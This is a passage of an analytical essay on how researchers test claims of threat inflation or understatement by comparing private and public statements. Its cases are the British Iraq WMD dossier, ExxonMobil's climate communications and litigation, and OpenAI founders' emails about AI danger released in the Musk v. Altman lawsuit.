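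| September 24 | Blair's foreword to the published dossier | The intelligence has established it "beyond doubt" |
| October 28 | Secret JIC assessment | Intelligence "indicates" production |

In British intelligence assessments, "judge" is a stronger word than "indicates". The last row matters most because, if Report X had really convinced the committee, the wording of its next secret assessment should have become firmer, as the dossier's did. A defender could reply that by late October the promised material was overdue and confidence had fallen again. That defence doesn't apply to the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons facilities, which the drafters upgraded from an indication to a judgment in the same week, even though Herring and Robinson found no new intelligence on the subject.

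At a drafting meeting on September 17, experts from the Defence Intelligence Staff objected to the wording of the claim that Iraq could launch WMD within 45 minutes of an order. Their deputy chief overruled them, citing new intelligence, Report X, that was too sensitive for them to see. The experts gave way, though Jones put his objections in writing. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, later testified that Dearlove had let the report into the dossier "through assertion". Dearlove insisted to the Iraq Inquiry that the dossier contained nothing from it. Herring and Robinson think he kept its details out but allowed claims that depended on it.

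Some emails and minutes from these weeks are stronger evidence of deliberate exaggeration than others. An official wrote on September 11 that Downing Street wanted the document "as strong as possible within the bounds of the available intelligence", which an honest advocate might also request. A minute that Desmond Bowen of the Cabinet Office sent to Scarlett that day is stronger evidence. Bowen acknowledged that phrases like "it is almost certain" would make the dossier look more like a proper assessment, but warned that opponents would add up the judgments "on which we do not have absolute clarity". He treated expressions of doubt as a political risk even though he knew the doubt was real.

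Herring and Robinson conclude that the use of Report X was deliberate deception, by distortion and omission. They write that officials "gambled that deception would become vindication". The officials may have fooled themselves about whether the proof would arrive, but they knew they didn't yet have it.

Sincere misperception could plausibly explain any single change of a verb in a hurried week, but it doesn't fit Scarlett's March minute, in which he spelled out what the change would conceal. Hutton, the judge who investigated the death of the weapons expert David Kelly, considered whether anyone in Downing Street was responsible for including intelligence which they "knew or suspected was incorrect or misleading". He largely cleared the government, though Hennessy recounts that he thought Blair's press staff might have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett, which would make the strengthened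 wording sincere.

Intentions are also easier to establish for individuals than for the group. The documents show particular officials proposing specific distortions, but they are weaker evidence that everyone who approved the dossier knew how far it went beyond the intelligence. Herring and Robinson argue that there is no evidence that anyone misunderstood Report X, though they can't identify who decided to strengthen the wording.

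### Matching the American claims

The British drafters were also watching Washington. John Prados and Christopher Ames, writing for the National Security Archive, compared the drafts of the British dossier with those of the CIA's white paper, which the Bush administration had commissioned in May 2002. They also used dated emails and speeches to trace when a claim appeared in one country and then in the other.

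The best sequence of events that Prados and Ames present concerns how soon Iraq could build a nuclear bomb if it obtained fissile material from abroad. Scarlett's draft of September 10 gave an estimate of at least two years. On September 12 Bush told the United Nations that Iraq could build one within a year. The next day British officials circulated his speech by email to compare it with the dossier, and Campbell saw a new draft with an estimate of one to two years. The published dossier kept that range. The Cabinet Office could not explain the change. Prados and Ames believe that officials altered the estimate to fit the speech, but they call this a "plausible conjecture" because no email gives the reason.

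An official did explain why the dossier mentioned the aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, and his reason had nothing to do with whether they were dangerous. Some British analysts doubted that the tubes were for a nuclear program, because Iraq would have had to re-engineer them substantially. Tim Dowse, who headed non-proliferation at the Foreign Office, told the Iraq Inquiry that at one point the drafters had not intended to mention them. But after Vice President Cheney talked about the tubes on television, Dowse said, "we felt that it would look odd if we said nothing on the subject".

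Some changes made Iraq look less threatening. Scarlett's draft said Iraq had "purchased" uranium from Africa, and after the CIA expressed doubts, the British weakened this to "sought". The published dossier also acknowledged that there was no definitive intelligence tying the tubes to a nuclear program. Paul Pillar, the intelligence officer who oversaw the American paper, told Prados and Ames that it was normal for allies to compare drafts, and that both sides wanted to avoid outright contradictions. Allies who sincerely agreed about the danger would also want to avoid them. But Pillar had said in a 2006 interview that the purpose of his own paper was to strengthen the case for war with the American public.

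On October 1 American intelligence agencies approved a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, and on October 4 the CIA published its white paper. The officials in charge had attached the estimate's main judgments to the public paper and removed the caveats. The two documents are the closest comparison in the collection because the speaker, the claims and the week were practically the same. In both versions the agencies held that Iraq had dangerous weapons programs, but they told only readers of the secret one how unsure they were.

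### Believing in the weapons and overstating the proof

The minute shows what ministers took for granted while planning, including the existence of Iraqi weapons. The drafts were written for publication, so they are poor evidence of private belief by themselves, but comparing them with the secret assessments shows how much certainty officials added. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a person can be convinced of something and still exaggerate how well they can prove it.

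Blair's foreword is the hardest case. He wrote that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons. The intelligence had not established this, and Blair had reason to know it, since Dearlove had told him twelve days earlier that the new source was unproven. Herring and Robinson decline to settle whether Blair also misstated his own confidence. He may have known that he was overclaiming, or he may have persuaded himself that he practically had the proof. When the Iraq Inquiry questioned him, he cited a March assessment that used the words "It was clear that". The March assessment that Herring and Robinson found uses such words about Iraq's policy of acquiring WMD, not about production. They could not tell whether Blair was evading the question or was confused.

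Lord Butler, who had led an official review of the intelligence in 2004, said in the House of Lords in 2007 that Blair sincerely believed Iraq had WMD and was seeking more, but had been "disingenuous" about the intelligence not proving it conclusively. If Blair was privately certain, "beyond doubt" misrepresented the evidence but not his own confidence. If he was, say, 80 percent sure, it also exaggerated the danger. None of these documents contains his private estimate.

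Herring and Robinson suspect that Blair cared less about whether Iraq had weapons in 2002 than about the chance that Saddam would one day develop them and pass them to terrorists. The British public was unlikely to support a war over something so improbable, so the government based its case on weapons that Iraq supposedly already had. If they are right, Blair was honestly afraid of Iraq both in private and in public, and researchers could find the exaggeration only by comparing exactly what he said he feared in each setting.

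## What comparisons of whole archives and hacked emails have found

The studies of the Iraq dossier followed a few claims through successive drafts. Researchers can also collect all the available documents from one speaker, classify each by fixed rules, and compare the counts for private and public statements. A critic using this method can't rely on one embarrassing line, because the counts also include documents that don't support the critic's case.

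Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, found that the oil company, which had been accused of misleading the public about global warming, sounded less worried in its newspaper advertisements than in its internal papers. This is understatement, but the same method would work equally well for a speaker accused of exaggerating a threat.

### Counting ExxonMobil's doubts

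In 2015 journalists at InsideClimate News published internal Exxon papers about climate change. ExxonMobil replied that the resulting allegations relied on "deliberately cherry-picked statements", posted some of the papers itself and challenged the public to read them all. Supran and Oreskes, of Harvard's history of science department, took up the challenge by analyzing 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 36 advertorials that ran in the New York Times between 1989 and 2004, and 47 conference papers, speeches, pamphlets and similar documents. Advertorials are advertisements that look like opinion articles.

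For each document, they marked the passages that accepted or doubted that global warming was real and caused by humans, and then classified the document's overall position as accepting the claim, doubting it, doing both or taking no position. One of the two coded all the documents. As a check, both separately coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position 89 percent of the time.

They also coded whether each document presented warming as serious and whether it expressed doubt that anyone could stop it at a reasonable cost. They checked whether each one mentioned "stranded assets", meaning oil, gas and coal that companies could never sell if governments limited emissions. The table compares the internal papers with the advertisements. The first two rows count only documents that took a position on the question in that row.

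| Question | Internal papers | Advertisements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is warming real and human-caused? | 16 of 20 accepted it | 21 of 26 doubted it and 3 accepted it |
| Is it serious? | 6 of 17 accepted it, 8 were mixed and 3 doubted it | 13 of 21 doubted it, 5 were mixed and 3 accepted it |
| Is it too hard or costly to stop? | 3 of 32 suggested so | 23 of 36 suggested so |
| Could fossil fuel reserves become stranded? | 7 of 32 raised the subject | None of 36 raised it |

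The gap is widest on the cause of warming and narrower on how serious it would be, the question most like those in disputes about threat inflation. Supran and Oreskes say positions on seriousness varied significantly across the four kinds of document, but their test gives an 11 percent probability that chance alone would produce so much variation, and researchers usually want less than 5 percent. The difference between just the advertisements and the peer-reviewed papers meets that standard, though only ten of those papers took a position on seriousness.

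### What the internal papers doubted

The figure of 16 out of 20 depends on a rule about reasonable doubt. Supran and Oreskes excused doubts about whether the world was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts about whether humans were responsible in documents from 1995 or earlier. By their account, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, first reached these two conclusions in those years. Without the rule, 3 of 18 internal papers accepted human-caused warming without expressing doubt, 11 were mixed, and 4 expressed only doubt.

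The rule is defensible, because much of the early doubt was about whether anyone could detect the warming yet. A 1982 Exxon briefing said there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", and that a trend would probably not be detectable before 1995. It also estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could raise the average temperature by 1.3 to 3.1 degrees Celsius. The two statements are consistent, because scientists can predict warming before they can detect it. Quoting only one of them would make Exxon's scientists look either like skeptics or more certain than they were.

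A bigger difficulty is that the private and public statements mostly come from different periods. All but two of the internal papers predate the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertisements began in 1989 and were most numerous in the late 1990s. Only four of the 20 internal papers that took a position fall within the years of the advertisements. So the main comparison is largely between Exxon's internal papers from the early 1980s and newspaper advertisements published a decade or more later.

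The evidence for human-caused warming grew stronger over the decade, so any sincere increase in the company's doubt would have gone against it. The company's own scientists did not become more doubtful. Haroon Kheshgi, its principal climate scientist, contributed to the chapter of the IPCC's 1995 report that found a "discernible human influence on global climate". In 1997 alone, nine of the company's advertisements promoted doubt. This is good evidence that people at the company knew better than the advertisements suggested. But Kheshgi's work was public, so for the late 1990s the contrast is mostly between two kinds of public statement, one with perhaps hundreds of readers and the other with millions. It doesn't show what the executives who approved the advertisements privately thought.

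The private and public statements that match most closely in date and subject come from Mobil, a separate company until it merged with Exxon in 1999. In 1995 Mobil co-wrote a primer on climate science as part of the Global Climate Coalition. The primer rejected the contrarian theories then in circulation because they offered no convincing argument against the conventional account of greenhouse warming. Two years later Mobil told readers in an advertisement that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". A defender could truthfully say that the exact size of that role was still unknown. In Mearsheimer's terms the advertisement would then be spin rather than a lie, but it left readers with more doubt than Mobil's own primer supported.

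There is also some direct evidence of intent. Supran and Oreskes cite proposals in Exxon planning documents from 1988 and 1989 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in scientific conclusions about the greenhouse effect. The wording shows that the public emphasis was a choice, but it is less damning than Scarlett's 2002 minute about obscuring how unexceptional Iraq was, since a person can emphasize an uncertainty he believes is real.

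### The company's objections and a larger sample

ExxonMobil first objected in 2017 by quoting a handful of sentences from two advertisements that it said undercut the analysis. Oreskes and Supran (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, answered that both advertisements were already among the 187 documents. That answer is sufficient because their claim was about proportions, which a few exceptions don't refute.

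Vijay Swarup, the company's vice president of research and development, raised better objections in a comment the journal published in 2020. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarizes them, though the outlet is hardly neutral because it had published many of the internal papers. Swarup argued that the study compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's internal papers and research, and so found an inconsistency between two different companies. He also complained that the advertisements were a tiny share of those Mobil had published, and that the environmental group Greenpeace had picked them.

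Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered the first objection partly by saying that ExxonMobil inherited legal and moral responsibility for both companies when they merged. That may settle who should pay damages, but it doesn't show whether Mobil's advertising staff in 1997 believed what they published, because a merger can't give them the beliefs of Exxon's scientists in 1982. Supran and Oreskes also showed what Mobil itself knew. In a 1983 status report, Mobil employees wrote that a doubling of carbon dioxide, likely within the next century, could warm the world by 3 to 6 degrees Fahrenheit if no natural process offset it. They noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" but also warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Together with the 1995 primer, this report makes the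 case against Mobil reasonably strong even without Exxon's papers.

Swarup's objection doesn't apply to advertisements published after the merger, some of which were among the most misleading. A 2000 advertisement titled "Unsettled Science" used a reconstruction of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea to emphasize natural climate variation. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who produced the data, called this "very misleading" because one patch of the Atlantic does not represent the planet.

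But there is very little private material from the merged company to compare with its public statements. In the one example that Supran and Oreskes quote, from 2002, the writer complains of the IPCC's "all-too-apparent bias" toward playing down uncertainty, which is close to what the company was saying in public. They class the document as internal but also cite it as an example of how the company wrote to government officials. If officials were the audience, the writer had good reason to repeat the company's public position, and the document is little evidence that the company said the same thing in private.

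To answer the complaint about sampling, Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, searched a newspaper archive for the companies' names and for words connected with climate change. With the earlier collection, this gave them 1,448 advertisements. Eight research assistants did most of the screening for relevance, and Supran and Oreskes coded the remaining 267. Most took no position on climate change, which explains why the original sample was such a small share of what Mobil had published.

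| Advertisements taking a position on human-caused warming | Number | Doubted it | Accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original sample, 1989–2004 | 26 | 81% | 12% |
| Larger sample, 1989–2004 | 39 | 72% | 21% |
| Larger sample, all years (1972–2009) | 61 | 51% | 38% |

Supran and Oreskes say the larger sample reinforces their conclusion. It does make the conclusion more secure, since a company can no longer blame Greenpeace's choices for the result, but it also makes the gap smaller. The 13 additional advertisements from 1989 to 2004 added seven to the count for doubt and five to the count for acceptance, a much more even split than in the original sample. (These are net changes, because Supran and Oreskes also revised a few of their earlier codes.) Swarup was therefore right that the first collection overrepresented doubt, but wrong that this invalidated the finding, because nearly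 three-quarters of the advertisements in the larger sample still expressed doubt.

After 2004, acceptance became more common, but it was nearly always implicit. For example, an advertisement would discuss how to cut emissions without saying that emissions were warming the planet. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, later used software to compare the vocabulary of 180 of the company's documents. They found that the company had overemphasized some terms in public and avoided others, and had relied heavily on talk of climate "risk" and consumer "demand". Using software makes the results less vulnerable to a coder's bias, but a difference in vocabulary is even weaker evidence of a difference in belief. People use simpler and more cautious language in a newspaper than in a technical memo, whatever they believe.

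Each side has also attacked the other's funding. Swarup relied on a critical review of the study by Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on content analysis. Supran and Oreskes pointed out that ExxonMobil had hired her to write it for its defense against lawsuits, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. The company complains that the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the original study. These are reasons to check the work carefully, but they don't show that any document was put in the wrong category. According to Supran and Oreskes, Swarup challenged none of their findings about the 187 documents they had coded.

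### Two carbon costs in a New York court

In 2018 the attorney general of New York sued ExxonMobil, which had told investors that it took the cost of future climate rules into account when it planned its business. The state alleged that the company used lower costs in private, in effect keeping "two sets of books", as PBS's *Exxon Mobil wins lawsuit over climate change risks* puts it. This alleged gap was the reverse of the one in the advertisements, because the company seemed to expect more expensive climate rules in public than in its private planning.

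In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, the investigation and pretrial exchange of evidence lasted three and a half years, and ExxonMobil had to produce millions of pages. After a trial with 18 witnesses, the judge found for the company and explained that the two sets of numbers measured different things (Ostrager, 2019).

The first number was a "proxy cost of carbon", which one team used to estimate how far all the world's climate policies might reduce demand for oil and gas. In wealthy countries it would reach about $60 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2030 and $80 in 2040. A higher proxy cost reduced expected demand, and so lowered the oil price the company assumed when it judged a new project. The second was a greenhouse gas cost, which planners entered as a project expense if they expected a government to charge for the project's emissions. It was usually lower, because it covered only the rules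 that would apply directly to that project.

Suppose an oil field emits 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year in a province that taxes a tenth of those emissions at $20 a ton. Its planners would enter an expense of $200,000 a year. If they applied the $80 proxy cost to every ton, the expense would be $8 million, or 40 times as much. A planner could believe in both figures, because the first is a local tax bill and the second represents everything governments might do to discourage people from burning oil.

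Something like this happened in Alberta, a Canadian province that was a focus of the state's case. Alberta charged for only a percentage of emissions, at rates below the default figures in ExxonMobil's internal planning guide. The company's planners used the actual rates, following the guide's instruction to use better local information when they had it. Before the first witness testified, the state conceded that the proxy cost and the project cost had separate purposes. The two sides still disputed how the company had portrayed them to investors.

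The state had some evidence on that point. In the 2014 report at the center of the case, ExxonMobil described its proxy cost as an effort to quantify what government policies "could cost to our investment opportunities". It then said in the same paragraph that its businesses had to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate" when they sought funding. A reader could easily think the two were the same number. Rex Tillerson, then the chief executive, told shareholders in 2016 that the price of carbon in the company's forecast "gets put into all of our economic models". At least one analyst, Rodger Reed of Wells Fargo, seems to have been confused. He wrote that Exxon placed a proxy cost on all its future developments, and Ostrager accepts that he apparently thought it was counted as an expense.

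Ostrager nevertheless concluded that the disclosures were not misleading. Several of the company's publications mentioned both costs, and he thought they made the distinction clear enough, though he acknowledged that the crucial sentence could have been printed in bold. William Colton, the executive who edited that sentence, had wanted to be "more precise" about how the company applied carbon costs to projects. If that was his aim, it is hard to reconcile with a plan to obscure the difference between the two costs.

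The state also argued that ExxonMobil revealed its wrongdoing in June 2014, less than three months after publishing the report, when it partly aligned the two costs for the years from 2030 onward. Although the timing looks suspicious, the evidence at trial showed that the company had been considering the change for at least four years before the report came out, and no witness supported the state's explanation.

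Much of the judgment is about a separate question, whether any misstatement would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Ostrager thought nobody would buy or sell shares because of speculative costs 20 or 30 years away. No investor testified to having been misled, and the share price did not rise when the report appeared. When an expert for the state recalculated 27 of the company's internal models with the higher proxy cost as an expense, the projects still earned an average return of 12.7 percent.

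These findings help explain why the state lost, but they provide little evidence about sincerity, because a company can lie about something that doesn't affect its share price. Some investors also did act on what ExxonMobil told them. Two groups withdrew shareholder proposals in return for the company's promise to publish more about climate risk. Natasha Lamb, the research director of one of them, Arjuna Capital, was a fierce critic of the company, but she testified that it had published the reports in good faith.

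The court never had to decide what executives believed about global warming. New York's securities law doesn't require proof of intent, and the state dropped the two fraud claims that did before closing arguments had finished. Ostrager wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". So the verdict doesn't contradict Supran and Oreskes, who were studying advertisements about climate science, and it doesn't show that those advertisements were honest. It does show that two numbers with similar names can look like evidence that a company knew the truth privately and lied in public, when the numbers had different purposes.

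### Reading doubts in stolen emails

The closest precedent for accusing experts of exaggeration is the 2009 hacking of climate scientists' emails. Critics search such emails for private doubts about a danger that the scientists describe confidently in public. The ExxonMobil papers give a rough idea of how often people who accept a danger write down their doubts about it. When the rule on reasonable doubt is not applied, 15 of the 18 internal papers that took a position contained some doubt about human-caused warming, although most also accepted it. Supran and Oreskes found that the company's scientists and executives generally knew of the developing science and accepted it.

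The rate among university scientists could well be lower, because an oil company has its own reasons to dwell on uncertainty and formal memos differ from emails. Doubt is still a normal part of how researchers discuss a risk among themselves, so one doubtful sentence in a stolen email is weak evidence against its writer.

A private estimate that differed from the published one would be much more informative. Exxon's scientists had no obvious reason to inflate the private estimates of future warming they made for their employer. In 1984 one of them, Henry Shaw, told a company conference that Exxon expected warming of 1.3 to 3.1 degrees Celsius, compared with 1.5 to 4.5 degrees in projections by leading research institutions. Exxon's range was somewhat lower, but the two mostly overlapped.

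This is some evidence that mainstream projections of the time were not wildly inflated, because researchers whose employer would have preferred lower projections privately reached similar ones. It can't show what the scientists whose emails were stolen believed.

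## Emails and diaries of OpenAI's founders

The founders of OpenAI wrote to one another about the danger of AI for years before ChatGPT existed, and a lawsuit has made many of those messages public. Elon Musk started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and gave it about $38 million in its early years. He first sued in 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). He accused Altman and Brockman of promising him a charity and then building a business. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, reports that Musk wanted the judge to undo OpenAI's conversion, remove both men and award more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

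In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust to trial (MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion*, 2026). On May 18 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to reject the two claims before it, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, against OpenAI and its founders. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors found Musk had brought both claims too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that his company xAI had gone to that court by July, but in a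 separate case about trade secrets.

Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) points out that the jurors did not rule on the merits, so the verdict doesn't settle whether anyone lied to Musk about the nonprofit. Nobody asked the jury whether the founders believed their own warnings about AI, and the documents are more useful than the verdict for answering that question.

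### Who chose the messages

OpenAI released the first batch of emails in March 2024 to show that Musk had backed its fundraising. In one, he told the founders they needed "billions per year immediately" (Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024)). Court filings made more emails public, and in December OpenAI replied with a second selection, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). A compilation on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, arranges these emails by date. The trial then added hundreds of pages of exhibits, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes one by one up to May 1.

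Most of this material came from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Readers therefore have what one litigant or the other wanted them to see, and some of it is incomplete. In December 2018, for example, Musk wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of" a person whose name OpenAI blacked out in its version. In the trial exhibit, the name is Demis, meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind. Without the name, it is much harder to work out what Musk was afraid of.

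### Fear of AI and fear of whoever controls it

The table lists the main private messages about danger. AGI in these messages stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses humans across most intellectual work.

| Date | From and to | Words | Where the danger lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2015 | Altman to Musk | Safety "should be a first-class requirement" | AI itself |
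| November 2015 | Musk to Altman | "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" | AI itself |
| February 2016 | Musk to Brockman | "If they win, it will be really bad news" | DeepMind |
| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever to Musk and Altman | OpenAI's goal is "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" | Hassabis, or Musk |
| January 2018 | Brockman to Musk | "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" | AI itself |
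| February 2018 | Shivon Zilis to Musk | "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slows Hassabis | DeepMind |
| February 2023 | Musk to Altman | "the fate of civilization is at stake" | OpenAI |

Musk wrote or received all seven, partly because his lawsuit produced the archive. The archive contains very little of what Altman or Brockman told friends who had no connection with Musk, which would be better evidence.

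Musk's messages are the easiest to interpret, because he was the donor and had little reason to feign fear for Altman's benefit. In the November email, he explained why he would give the new lab time that SpaceX and Tesla needed. If he really believed AI was such a threat, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He went on to say that he couldn't be lukewarm and would have to admit publicly that he was involved, which suggests the "if" didn't express doubt. He also sounded worried in public, enough that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called his fears "hysterical" in 2016 and complained about people who "fearmonger" about AI.

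His private estimates are less reliable. In February 2016 he told the founders that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. In the same email he said he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and in December 2018 he told Altman to "always overestimate" them. If he followed his own advice, he exaggerated some of the fear in these emails to make his staff hurry. Comparing a speaker's private and public statements can't reveal exaggeration if he inflates the threat equally in both.

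Brockman and Sutskever's email of September 20, 2017, "Honest Thoughts", is more persuasive because they were telling Musk, a donor, something he didn't want to hear. The founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk would control at first. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that it made no sense to guard against a dictatorship by Hassabis while making one by Musk possible. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

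Someone who was only feigning fear to please Musk would probably not have claimed to fear Musk's own control. But the argument also suited the writers, because diluting his control would have left more for everyone else. The argument was about who would control an AGI. It assumed that somebody might soon build one, and only briefly criticized experts who "don't think that AI safety is an issue".

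Zilis, an adviser to Musk who acted as his link to OpenAI and later joined its board, was blunter. Just after Musk decided to leave the board in February 2018, she texted him that it was "fundamentally irresponsible" not to find a way to slow Hassabis or alter his path. Musk doubted that he could. She had some reason to echo Musk's fears, since he was her employer and already dreaded Hassabis, and in the same conversation she offered to stay friendly with OpenAI to keep information flowing to him. But she was also pressing him to act when he had more or less given up. Without a public statement of hers on the same subject, we can't tell whether she expressed more or less alarm in private than in public.

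### What the founders expected, and what they announced

Sutskever evidently expected AGI, although people who warn about it are sometimes suspected of not expecting it. In July 2017 he wrote to Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He thought finding that algorithm would take a further two to four years. He also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and that OpenAI would solve adversarial examples, inputs that trick an image classifier, by the end of August.

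Sutskever seems to have been sincere but overconfident. He was writing to the man funding OpenAI, who would enjoy hearing such forecasts, but inventing one that was due in seven weeks would have made little sense when the funder would still be around in September to check it. This affects how to judge the public warnings, because someone who privately expects AGI within a decade isn't exaggerating when he tells reporters so, even if he turns out to be wrong.

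The public texts from these years were, if anything, calmer than the emails. In December 2015 Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs of OpenAI's launch announcement, the part Musk said would be "what everyone reads". Both drafts are about benefiting humanity and spreading the technology widely, and neither mentions an existential threat, a phrase Musk had used to Altman only weeks before. Musk's stated reason was that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". This is a mild understatement gap, since it concerns only the opening of the announcement.

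A similar difference appears later. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into the problem of controlling AI because winning was pointless "if everyone dies". The draft announcement of OpenAI's new company, which Altman sent to Musk in March 2019, was much milder. It expressed concern about "AGI's potential to cause rapid change", including through machines that pursue the wrong goals. The comparison is loose because the two statements have different authors and are more than a year apart, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI expressed more alarm in public than in private.

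Brockman's email also contains the closest thing in the archive to private reassurance. He wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he believed that, his long-run estimate of the danger may have been fairly low. But Musk had told him nine hours earlier that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure, and Brockman was trying to keep him. In the same email, he called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and listed work on safety among the ways to retain it. So he saw the public relations value of caring about safety, which is compatible with actually caring about it.

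### Did Altman borrow Musk's fears?

A less flattering reading of Altman's emails is that he told Musk what Musk wanted to hear because he needed him. In his first message in the archive, from May 2015, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "someone other than Google" should therefore do it first. That argument suited Musk, who feared Google. In June Altman called safety a first-class requirement and invited Musk to help govern the lab, and by October he was asking him for money. These messages are weak evidence of Altman's sincerity because he was writing to a donor.

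Altman sometimes repeated Musk's exact words. In his draft for the launch, Musk described AI as "an extension of all individual human wills" and used the phrase "the spirit of liberty". Altman's version, an hour later, kept both phrases. However, Musk had just sent him the text to work on, and people tend to keep most of a donor's wording when they edit it.

The dates somewhat favor Altman. He publicly warned about superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015, three months before the first of these emails. He could already have been courting Musk with that warning, but this would have required a longer deception than the emails alone suggest.

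Altman's proposals were also fairly specific. He suggested a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November 2015 he planned bylaws under which the board would have to consent before OpenAI released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Promises to a donor are easy to make, but these would have constrained Altman if he had carried them out, and he could have offered something less restrictive if he had thought the danger was imaginary.

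In a June 2015 email, Altman told Musk that he wanted to hold back "the regulation letter" until the lab was under way, then publish it as though starting the lab had set him thinking about what limits AI needed. The public would have thought the idea was new, when he had planned it for months. The plan to start the lab before calling for rules is relevant to the suspicion that OpenAI sought regulatory capture. But Altman didn't write that he wanted the rules to hinder competitors, and he had told Musk in May that the lab would "aggressively support all regulation". The email shows that he was managing how he presented his views, but nothing in it indicates that he was making them up.

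Altman's colleagues had doubts about him as well. In the "Honest Thoughts" email, Brockman and Sutskever told him they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats this as evidence that they had serious concerns about him as early as 2017. The email supports this reading, because it shows that two people who had worked closely with him for almost two years couldn't tell what he wanted. His only reply in the published thread was that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

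But Brockman and Sutskever were asking about Altman's ambition. A man can want power above all and still think that AI might kill everyone, and he may want the power partly for that reason. The same email also offers evidence against the idea that Altman simply echoed Musk. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had been ready to sweep the question of who would control AGI "under the rug while Sam stood his ground". By then Altman was resisting Musk, his largest donor, on the subject Musk cared about most. This doesn't prove that Altman was acting on principle, since he wanted to be chief executive himself.

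Overall, the archive gives modest support to the view that Altman's early fear was real. The evidence would be stronger if it included even one candid message about AI from him to someone whose help he didn't need. He could be careful even in a text that historians would normally class as private, between two old friends. When Musk complained about OpenAI's valuation in 2022, Altman asked Zilis what to say and checked his reply with her before sending it.

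### Openness as a recruiting strategy

The founders' public and private statements differ more clearly on openness. In the launch drafts, they promised to disseminate AI technology "as broadly as possible". Three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded his colleagues a message from a critic, whom The Verge identifies as Hassabis. The critic warned that giving AI away would not magically make it safe and might increase the danger, and linked to a blog post making that case.

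Sutskever answered on January 2, 2016 that the post concerned the risk of a "hard takeoff", in which AI quickly becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that publishing everything would then help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

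The two discrepancies here concern future openness and recruitment, and the first did not last long. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a fact checker at Wired, writing that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved the wording. So within three months the founders were willing to tell a journalist that they might become less open. They were less forthcoming about recruitment. In his draft, Brockman presented openness as what would most benefit the world and did not mention that it was also a way to hire people whom Google could pay more.

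The private emails support a charge of spin about openness. But they are evidence against the charge that the founders exaggerated the danger, because the reason Sutskever gave for future secrecy was that AI might be dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI was three weeks old in January 2016 and had nothing to sell, so there is less reason to suspect him of using safety as an excuse to keep valuable secrets than there would be for a company with products.

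### Brockman's diary

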